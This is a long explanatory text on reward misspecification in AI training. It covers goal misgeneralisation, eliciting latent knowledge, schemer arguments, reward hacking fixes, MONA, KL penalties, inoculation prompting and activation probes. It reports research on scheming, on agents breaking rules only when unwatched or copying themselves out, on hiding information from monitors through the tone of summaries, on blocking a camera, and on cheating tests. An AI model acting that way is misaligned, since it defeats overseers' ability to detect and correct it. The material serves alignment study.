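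### An agent that ran past the coin

An agent can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally by comparing the explanation that the agent is optimising some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the first explanation makes the agent's behaviour more probable than the second does and the agent still earns a low reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify what counts as low.

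Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end.

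A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment, training an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random positions, the agent got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. But an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time. The paper plausibly attributes the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

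Small changes to training can add levels in which running to the end no longer earns the same reward as getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent learned to find it anywhere.

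*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) provides further evidence that such agents fail because of their goals rather than a lack of skill. It scored agents in three similar environments on both the right goal and the wrong one. Agents that did badly on the right goal could still pursue the wrong one effectively, even though the wrong goal was not used in training.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way, the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and tested them for over 10 million episodes. They found that the agents had learned to detect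 the object through one colour channel of the image. The choice of channel was arbitrary, and retraining with a different random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

The designers of CoinRun could break the tie because they knew where the coin was. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case where nobody can supply the answer needed to break the tie.

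In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks perfect. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have internally represented the fact that the camera would no longer show the real state of the room. Its internals would then contain information about the tampering that its forecast doesn't reveal.

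Christiano and colleagues consider giving the predictor a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, in the hope that it would then answer honestly in situations they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would fit the training data. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. The two give the same answer and earn the same reward wherever the person would be right. But when tampering fools the person, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

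Mistakes in the training labels make the problem worse, because the reward then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If people label 10 of 1,000 training questions wrongly, a perfect direct translator agrees with 990 labels, while a perfect human simulator agrees with all 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues look for a remedy through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. In most of their examples, the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They don't think a real model would be so tidy, but they want a method that works however the predictor reasons.

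Some proposals change the training data. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these questions wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick that a person might think of. It would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

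AI assistants might teach people the physics the predictor has learned. But explaining everything it has learned may take far more computation than training it did, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little computation. Another proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's model of the world that would let them predict best. In the worst case, the resulting model would have no variable corresponding to a diamond or a robber, so people could use it to forecast the video but not to answer questions about the diamond.

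Since better data didn't seem to be enough, the remaining proposals penalise features of the reporter's computation. A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while translation becomes more complicated as the predictor does. If a predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, it takes a long translation to work out how many people are in the room.

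A penalty on computing time fails for a similar reason if the questions are easy enough, since imitating a person's reasoning may then be faster than translating. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker and leave open the possibility that a well-chosen set of hard questions would make translation faster.

Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out what happens to the diamond. The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with it, the human simulator can conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, even before the predictor has worked out whether he takes it.

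The human simulator would work with any predictor that produces a video, so a trainer could penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by checking that it was attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it wasn't. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a set of physical laws might be, the check adds little complexity to the reporter.

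A trainer could also compare answers across inputs, and be suspicious of a reporter that describes tampering in one case but denies it in a nearly identical case where the signs are hidden. A bad reporter might learn to keep its answers consistent, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this far from watertight. The Alignment Research Center later discussed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could still earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

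The counterexamples prove that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't measure how often a real network would learn to simulate a human. Some of the rejected methods might work in practice. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

### A penalty for getting caught

Just as mislabelled answers favour the human simulator, undetected misconduct favours an agent that misbehaves only when it can get away with it. Byrnes builds on this in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, pointing out that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same as a penalty for getting caught.

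Suppose overseers watch an agent on 95 per cent of occasions, and it loses 10 points for breaking a rule when watched but gains 1 for breaking it when unwatched. Breaking the rule every time earns −9.45 points per occasion on average, never breaking it earns 0, and breaking it only when unwatched earns 0.05. The agent therefore earns most by always obeying, unless it can tell when it is unwatched, in which case it earns most by breaking the rule only then.

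Byrnes expects this to end in scheming, by which he means pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. An agent that smuggled a copy of itself onto the internet could use the copy to buy computing power, run experiments or blackmail staff, and so raise almost any score. Byrnes admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, since reinforcement learning doesn't generally find the best possible strategy. His argument is mainly about future AI that learns and plans as the brain does. He extends it to language models only if most of their competence comes to depend on reinforcement learning instead of pretraining, the earlier stage in which they learn to predict text.

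One objection is that "follow the rules" is simpler than "follow the rules unless you won't get caught", and training tends to favour simple solutions. Byrnes replies that reinforcement learning can already produce rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. He thinks simplicity could determine which rule the agent learns only if there were no evidence either way, and the agent will have seen that undetected violations earn more reward. This reply is sound if the agent finds enough such violations. But the advantage in the example is only 0.05 points each time, and a strong enough bias towards simplicity could outweigh it.

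Developers could also set traps, offering fake chances to misbehave and punishing the agent for taking them. Byrnes doubts that this would remove the desire to misbehave. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom guards have caught and punished several times for trying to escape. If the guards left and the door was open, the prisoner would still leave, because the punishments taught him only which attempts fail. However, the prisoner wanted to be free before anyone punished him, so Byrnes must also show that an agent in training would have a comparable desire.

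Better overseers are a more serious challenge to the argument. Christiano says he is most optimistic about rewards that get smarter as the agent does. Byrnes concedes that AI assistants might stop an agent from moving gradually from flattery to manipulation and worse, but he argues that they would still miss some violations. A commenter replied that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and objected that Byrnes was treating hostile AI as flawless and helpful AI as flawed.

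The example supports the commenter on this point, because overseers who miss 5 per cent of violations can still deter all of them if the agent can't predict which ones they will miss. Byrnes replied by narrowing his claim to what the agent would want. A small child who enjoys climbing trees may sincerely want to go to space, and keeping him on the ground is much easier than making sure he never enjoys being high up. Similarly, he argues, a few trivial violations that went unnoticed could make an agent want to commit much larger ones, even if it never got the chance.

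Critics can also point out that developers already train language models on human ratings, and these models don't try to launch coups. Byrnes answers that such training contributes little to their abilities, that developers limit how far it changes the weights, and that it rewards short tasks. He is more worried about training on automatically checked results, which has already produced models that lie and cheat. He thinks more such training could dilute the good behaviour that models acquire in pretraining. This is a prediction about future systems, so the good behaviour of present ones neither refutes nor supports it.

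Byrnes offers no experiment to show that small violations lead to a general wish to escape control. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed cheating on tests spread to wider misbehaviour, which is some evidence about a similar step. But inoculation prompting largely prevented that spread, so the reward for cheating didn't by itself determine how the behaviour generalised.

A commenter asked whether the argument applies to any imperfect reward, including one that reads an agent's internals, since the agent might learn to fake the signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed. He hopes some rewards of this kind will avoid the problem, but he hasn't yet shown how.

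### Whether reward becomes the goal

Some warnings about reinforcement learning assume that a capable agent will come to want reward itself. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing its task when it can do only one.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's computation is about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then its goal is to put rubbish away. Pressing the button would train it to pursue button presses instead, so it has a reason not to press it.

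Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. This is his answer to the usual argument that training selects agents with high reward and should therefore produce agents that seek it. For example, if an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly care about other things.

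This is an argument from underspecification, and it can't by itself rule out an agent that wants reward. Turner thinks such an agent is unlikely because early in training an agent will be thinking about its task and not about reward. That is more doubtful for language models, which learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner says he hadn't analysed that case, and he limits the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question about the essay, records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

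Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that the recent cases of cheating do not refute his view. He distinguishes a model that finds an unintended solution to its task from one that pursues the reward signal. A commenter doubted that the distinction is natural, and the Hugging Face agents' interest in the scorer is indeed hard to classify as either.

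Byrnes's argument would hold even if Turner were right. Byrnes allows that his agent might sincerely want to write a good scientific paper, not just impress whoever grades it. A copy of itself on the internet could help it write a good paper too.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider range of possible motives, using what it calls the behavioral selection model. The model follows a chain of causes. An agent's actions affect its reward, the reward affects which behaviour training strengthens, and strengthened behaviour has influence once developers deploy the agent. Motives differ in which part of this chain they aim at:

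- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that this influence would let them achieve, such as long-term power, and seek reward as a means to it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives, for instance to write tidy code and to satisfy the user, that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all earn nearly the highest possible reward, so which one emerges depends on other influences, which Redwood Research calls "implicit priors". A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a kludge because training strengthens it on every task. A schemer has a single goal too, but it must also recognize that reward is worth seeking only while it serves that goal. If the agent never acts on that condition in training, the computation behind it may disappear,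 leaving a fitness-seeker. Byrnes's agent would partly avoid this loss because it uses its exception whenever a small violation goes unnoticed.

Even two agents that both want reward can differ. One may want the reward for the whole episode, and another only the return on its current action, which is the sum of later rewards with more distant ones counting less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. Trainers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of the episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals that reward, so both agents behave identically. Redwood Research thinks the second agent might be less dangerous, because it cares only about its present action, and taking over the world would require coordinating many actions.

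Redwood Research also describes an "honest test," in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own weights and training inside an isolated container. An agent that wanted reward and believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum. A schemer would have reason to decline and wait for a better opportunity. But training against failures on the test might simply teach the reward-seeking agent to disbelieve the offer, or might produce a schemer in its place.

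### What logic settles and what it leaves open

If two models earn equal rewards on every sample, those rewards can't distinguish them. This follows without any assumption about neural networks, as do the claims that wrong labels favour a reporter that reproduces them and that imperfect oversight favours an agent that can tell when nobody is watching. But these claims only compare the scores of possible models. Gradient descent may never reach the highest-scoring model, and logic alone can't determine which of several models with equal scores it will reach.

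The experiments with the coin and the coloured objects show that small networks sometimes learn the wrong goal, and that which goal they learn can depend on chance. They don't show how likely a much larger model is to simulate human beliefs or to scheme. Christiano and colleagues needed only to show that their bad reporter was possible, because they wanted a method that works in the worst case. Byrnes's stronger claim, that external rewards will eventually produce schemers, depends on how future systems generalise.

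A difference between two models affects what they do only if they would behave differently in some situation, and a trainer could in principle separate them by including that situation in training. For CoinRun, this meant moving the coin in a few levels. In the vault, people could stage the tampering but wouldn't know how to label the most sophisticated cases. With a schemer, the developers would know the right label but would have to stage an escape opportunity that the agent believed was real.

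## Improving the reward from outside

When a developer notices that a coding model exits before its tests have run, they can make the testing software count a missing result as a failure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this patching, and says that most work against reward hacking is of this kind. Patching requires somebody to notice the bad behaviour first. Other remedies try to guide or restrain training without finding the flaw, or to change what a model learns from a flawed reward.

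### Repairing environments and graders

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how much hardening the test environments reduces exploits by agents that use software tools. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the agents still completed about 83 per cent of the tasks. Of the individual changes, better protection of the evaluation helped most, followed by restricting which files the agents could open.

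The benchmark tested finished models. The remaining 0.8 per cent matters more during training, because the policy gradient can turn a cheat that first appears in one answer in a thousand into the usual answer.

Developers of large training runs therefore keep repairing environments as they train. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a run whose developers audited the environments before training, then merged 305 more fixes across 114 collections of environment code. Several public environments leaked answers. One returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another let the agent find the official repair in the project's edit history. Others contained broken tasks, some with empty problem statements, and agents are more likely to cheat when a task is impossible.

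According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the language model's developers had an AI "hack agent" search each training environment for leaks and weaknesses. They fixed the ones it found and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. A model that becomes better at finding exploits during training may still succeed where the agent failed, and the MiMo team also kept auditing throughout training.

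### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Some rewards are accurate but too rare to learn from. An agent that gets a point only for a finished program may make thousands of failed attempts before it earns one. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping.

These additions can change what the agent learns to do. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point. In a simplified version from Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1 point. The agent earns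 more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

The remedy is to take the 3 points away again when the bicycle moves back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form of this idea. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it gets the usual reward plus

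γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The agent can't affect the state it starts in, so every policy's expected total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

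*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong, and says that it also survives changes to the potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes along with the policy. These claims are compatible because the terms in the telescoping sum still cancel if the number added when the agent enters a state is the same as the number subtracted when it leaves. They don't cancel if the trainer updates the potential in between and subtracts the new number.

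*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, a bonus on every step can favour an agent that puts off finishing. Many designers make such changes anyway. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied rewards written by language models and found that they lacked this guarantee of safety because they included terms such as penalties for standing still.

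Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping affects a Q-learner in the same way as using the potentials for its initial estimates of how good each state is, which experience can then correct. For a policy gradient that uses the total reward from each step onwards, shaping subtracts Φ(s) from that total, so the potential acts as a baseline.

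The proof holds for any original reward, including a flawed one. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a program that cheats on the tests and 0.4 on average for honest work, and the potential of its starting state is 0.3. Shaping subtracts 0.3 from both totals, leaving 0.7 and 0.1, so cheating still earns 0.6 more. Because shaping preserves the ranking of policies, any two policies that the original reward ranked wrongly stay in the wrong order.

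### Confusing reward with value

A potential estimates a state's value, the reward an agent can expect from there onwards. A designer might instead add this value to the agent's reward every time it visits the state, without subtracting anything when it leaves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that even a small mistake of this kind can have very bad results.

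Their example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state that gives no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 per cent. A successful attempt takes it to a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the goal, which gives it 20 points and returns it to the waiting state. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 points per step over the long run.

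Suppose the designer now gives 1 point for being on the stepping stone, because it leads to the goal. Under this altered reward, an agent that keeps moving on gets about 0.21 points per step, while an agent that stays on the stepping stone gets 1. The second agent scores higher, even though it earns −1 per step by the designer's real standard, the lowest score possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward leads to this result when the reward at the goal is large enough and leaving the waiting state is hard enough.

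People can introduce the error without writing a reward. In the usual method of learning a reward from human choices, a person compares two short stretches of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes the person chose the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single moves from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward will equal the value plus a constant.

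A similar error occurred when Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Reaching the top rung is progress, so the agent received reward for it and stayed there indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and whose reward is learned from professional therapists' choices. Asking a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute is a good early step in treatment, so the AI would be rewarded for it. But cured patients leave, and the AI gets no further reward from them, so it could get the most reward by repeating the first exercise for years.

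The result about learned rewards holds for a wide range of environments, but Marklund and colleagues prove that the error leads to the worst possible behaviour only in the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever an agent can reach the goal only rarely and can linger at a promising stage. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to assume that people choose by both reward and prospects and to estimate the two separately. The estimates would have to separate them very accurately, because mixing them even slightly causes the failure in the three-state example.

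The potential formula suggests another remedy, which is to use an action's advantage as the reward. The advantage is the action's expected reward, plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the present one. This is the original reward shaped with value as the potential, so it preserves the best policy. Marklund and colleagues cite Bradley Knox and colleagues, who confirmed this but also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

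### Scoring the answer or scoring each step

Outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final answer, so a lucky guess on a mathematics problem earns the same credit as a sound proof. Process supervision, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed for language models in 2022, scores each step of the model's reasoning. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the first six steps can still earn credit, and the seventh gets a low score.

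The trainer then needs a way to judge every step. In formal mathematics, a program called Lean can check proofs automatically, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses its feedback on individual steps. The paper compares its step scores to a potential that rises while the proof is free of errors and collapses at the first mistake. It claims no formal guarantee, because the true value of an unfinished proof is unknown. For most other reasoning, a person or another model judges the steps and can get any of them wrong.

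Process supervision can also bring back the bicycle problem. If each valid step earns 0.1 points and the trainer adds up the scores, a proof padded with twenty trivial steps earns 2 points, while a five-step proof earns only 1.5, with 0.5 for its steps and 1 for its conclusion. Sensible scores for each step can still reward a bad plan, because an early step can make it easier to score well on later ones.

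### Training an agent to look one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues designed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to remove the reward for such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA strengthens it only according to

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only through actions whose usefulness the overseer can recognise in advance. If it sets up a trick that pays off three steps later, the payoff does nothing to reinforce the set-up.

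In the three-state example, rewarding the agent for value is safe if the agent is limited to one step. If the reward for each move were the value of the state it led to, this agent would move from the stepping stone to the goal, because the goal's value is about 1.2 points higher. An agent without this limit would stay on the stepping stone, because it could collect the same rewards again and again.

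Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same scores for both methods. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it learned.)

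In the second setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about the same figures when the applicant was English. MONA's decisions did not depend on nationality, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

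The monitor may have contributed little to the hidden signals. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still used tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before the training.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then end the episode. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then earned reward for pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

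To prevent cheating, the overseer had to be ignorant of the outcome. In another version of the loan task, approval depended on how well a frozen copy of the model made the decision. The model being trained then cheated again by learning to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. Shorter steps leave less room for this but require more judgements. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who questioned short-sighted training in 2020, raised the risk that a model trained this way could learn to plan ahead internally. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive from training, so a model might still pursue long-term aims it acquired elsewhere.

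The main objection is that such agents will be less capable. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as move 37, that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. Farquhar and colleagues concede the point and don't recommend MONA for present systems. They think it will be worth the lost capability once AI systems make plans that people can no longer check.

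A developer can choose an intermediate setting by letting the agent optimise over a few steps before relying on approval. In the grid experiment, longer horizons improved performance when the approval was inaccurate, but also made the agent more likely to block the camera. The grid is far simpler than the settings where this trade-off would matter.

### Penalising drift from the starting model

Trainers of language models commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, the training maximises

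E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of each unit of KL divergence. The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can prove the formula by solving it for the reward, which gives R(a) = β log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β log Z, and substituting this into the objective. The result is β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

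*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets the starting model as a prior belief about which answers are good and the reward as evidence that updates it. A larger β makes the evidence count for less. A flawed reward is misleading evidence, and the penalty only limits its effect on the model.

Suppose a cheat has a starting probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while honest answers earn 0.4. By the formula, the odds of the cheat against an honest answer are

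(0.001 / 0.999) × exp(0.6/β)

At β = 0.2, the exponential is about 20 and the cheat gets 2 per cent of the probability. At β = 0.1, it is about 403 and the cheat gets 29 per cent. At β = 0.05, it is about 163,000 and the cheat gets 99 per cent. Halving the penalty can therefore turn an occasional fault into the model's normal behaviour.

A strong penalty also limits how often good answers appear. If the answer with a starting probability of 0.001 were a correct proof, it too would appear only 2 per cent of the time at β = 0.2. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the penalty as limiting how much the policy changes but not the direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes the case where the starting model never gives a particular answer. The penalty can rule out an answer completely only in this case, and it does so whether the answer is good or bad.

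How well the penalty works also depends on the size of the reward's rare errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if large errors are rare enough, as with normally distributed noise, relaxing the penalty can bring unlimited real improvement. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not rare enough, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. For example, raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. If the reward overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average reward rises by 10, though the other 99 per cent of answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues found that existing reward models seemed to have the safer kind of error, but warned that future sources of reward might not.

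Some trainers periodically replace π₀ with the current model, which resets the penalty to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of full optimisation have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. In the example, a second round at β = 0.1 would therefore raise the probability of the cheat from 29 to 99 per cent. Yet in the paper's experiments, resetting gave significantly higher true reward than lowering β. The formula gives the result of training to completion, whereas real training stops earlier, with a result that depends on how the model was trained up to that point.

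### Changing what a flawed reward teaches

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions and leaves the reward as it is. During training, the prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as cheating, and the developer removes this request before people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to cheat only when told to.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with supervised training on examples of bad behaviour. In one experiment, every example was a program that passed the visible test by returning a fixed answer. A model trained with an added instruction to write code that would pass only the given test cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions tested, the model also wrote more correct programs than it had before training, probably because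 it had still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

These instructions also reduced a tendency to agree with users' wrong answers, a reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and harassment in replies to online posts. Instructions unrelated to the bad behaviour worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts doesn't alone explain the effect. The instructions that most often produced the behaviour in the untrained model usually worked best. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

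In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own training examples, so permission to cheat may lead it to produce more examples of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model had to reach a target number by arithmetic but could tamper with the test file instead. Two small models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated on nearly every training problem, but they almost never cheated once the prompt was removed. However, a model that cheats on nearly every problem gets little practice at solving them.

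In the reinforcement learning experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation largely stopped cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used the method in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites a finding by Wong and colleagues that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking itself.

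Permission to reward hack seems to prevent wider misbehaviour only when it is in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

In recontextualisation, a method from Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages cheating, so it cheats less often. The trainer then updates the model as though it had written them under a prompt that permits cheating. If an answer that cheats still earns a reward, the update mainly strengthens the model's tendency to cheat when permitted. The drawback is that the update is no longer the exact policy gradient, which requires answers sampled under the same prompt that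 the trainer uses for the update.

A model that has learned to cheat on request keeps the ability to cheat. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. It behaved well with ordinary prompts, but telling it "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back.

Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger impossible to type. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary, trained it to stand for the unwanted behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment. After a standard form of inoculation against reckless advice, typing the original English prompt made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned in the tests that could show an effect. With the new word, the figure was at most 8 per cent. The method also worked on reward hacking but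 failed on sycophancy and harassment.

The behaviour remained in the models after the word was deleted. Africa and Holmes used the models' weights to search for prompts that would bring it back, and succeeded on two of the three models. Another method, gradient routing, sends the updates from bad examples into a separate set of weights, which the developer then removes. Models trained this way showed less of the bad behaviour, but two of the three also lost more of the good behaviour that the same examples taught.

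## What inspecting the internals can show

Even with better rewards and repaired tests, a developer still judges a model by its behavior. The developer could tell apart the two flood models with equal records by looking for soil wetness and the date in their activations.

### How a probe works

Suppose the developer wants to know whether a flood model represents soaked ground. They gather data from mornings when someone measured the soil, and label each morning soaked or dry. They run the model on each morning's data and record the activations at one layer, which is one of the neural network's successive stages of calculation. Then they look for a direction, which is a list of weights, one for each activation, that makes the weighted sum of the activations high on soaked mornings and low on dry ones.

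A simple way to find it is to subtract averages. If μ₁ is the average list of activations on soaked mornings and μ₀ the average on dry ones, the direction is v = μ₁ − μ₀. A new list of activations h then gets the score

v·h / ‖v‖

where v·h multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose the layer has only two activations, which average (5.5, 1) on soaked mornings and (2.5, 5) on dry ones. Then v is (3, −4) and its length is 5. The soaked average scores 2.5 and the dry average −2.5, so the natural threshold is 0. A morning with activations (5, 3) scores 0.6, and the probe classifies the ground as soaked. Real layers have thousands of activations, and researchers often fit the direction by logistic regression instead, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Running the finished probe costs almost nothing, because the model computes the activations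 anyway.

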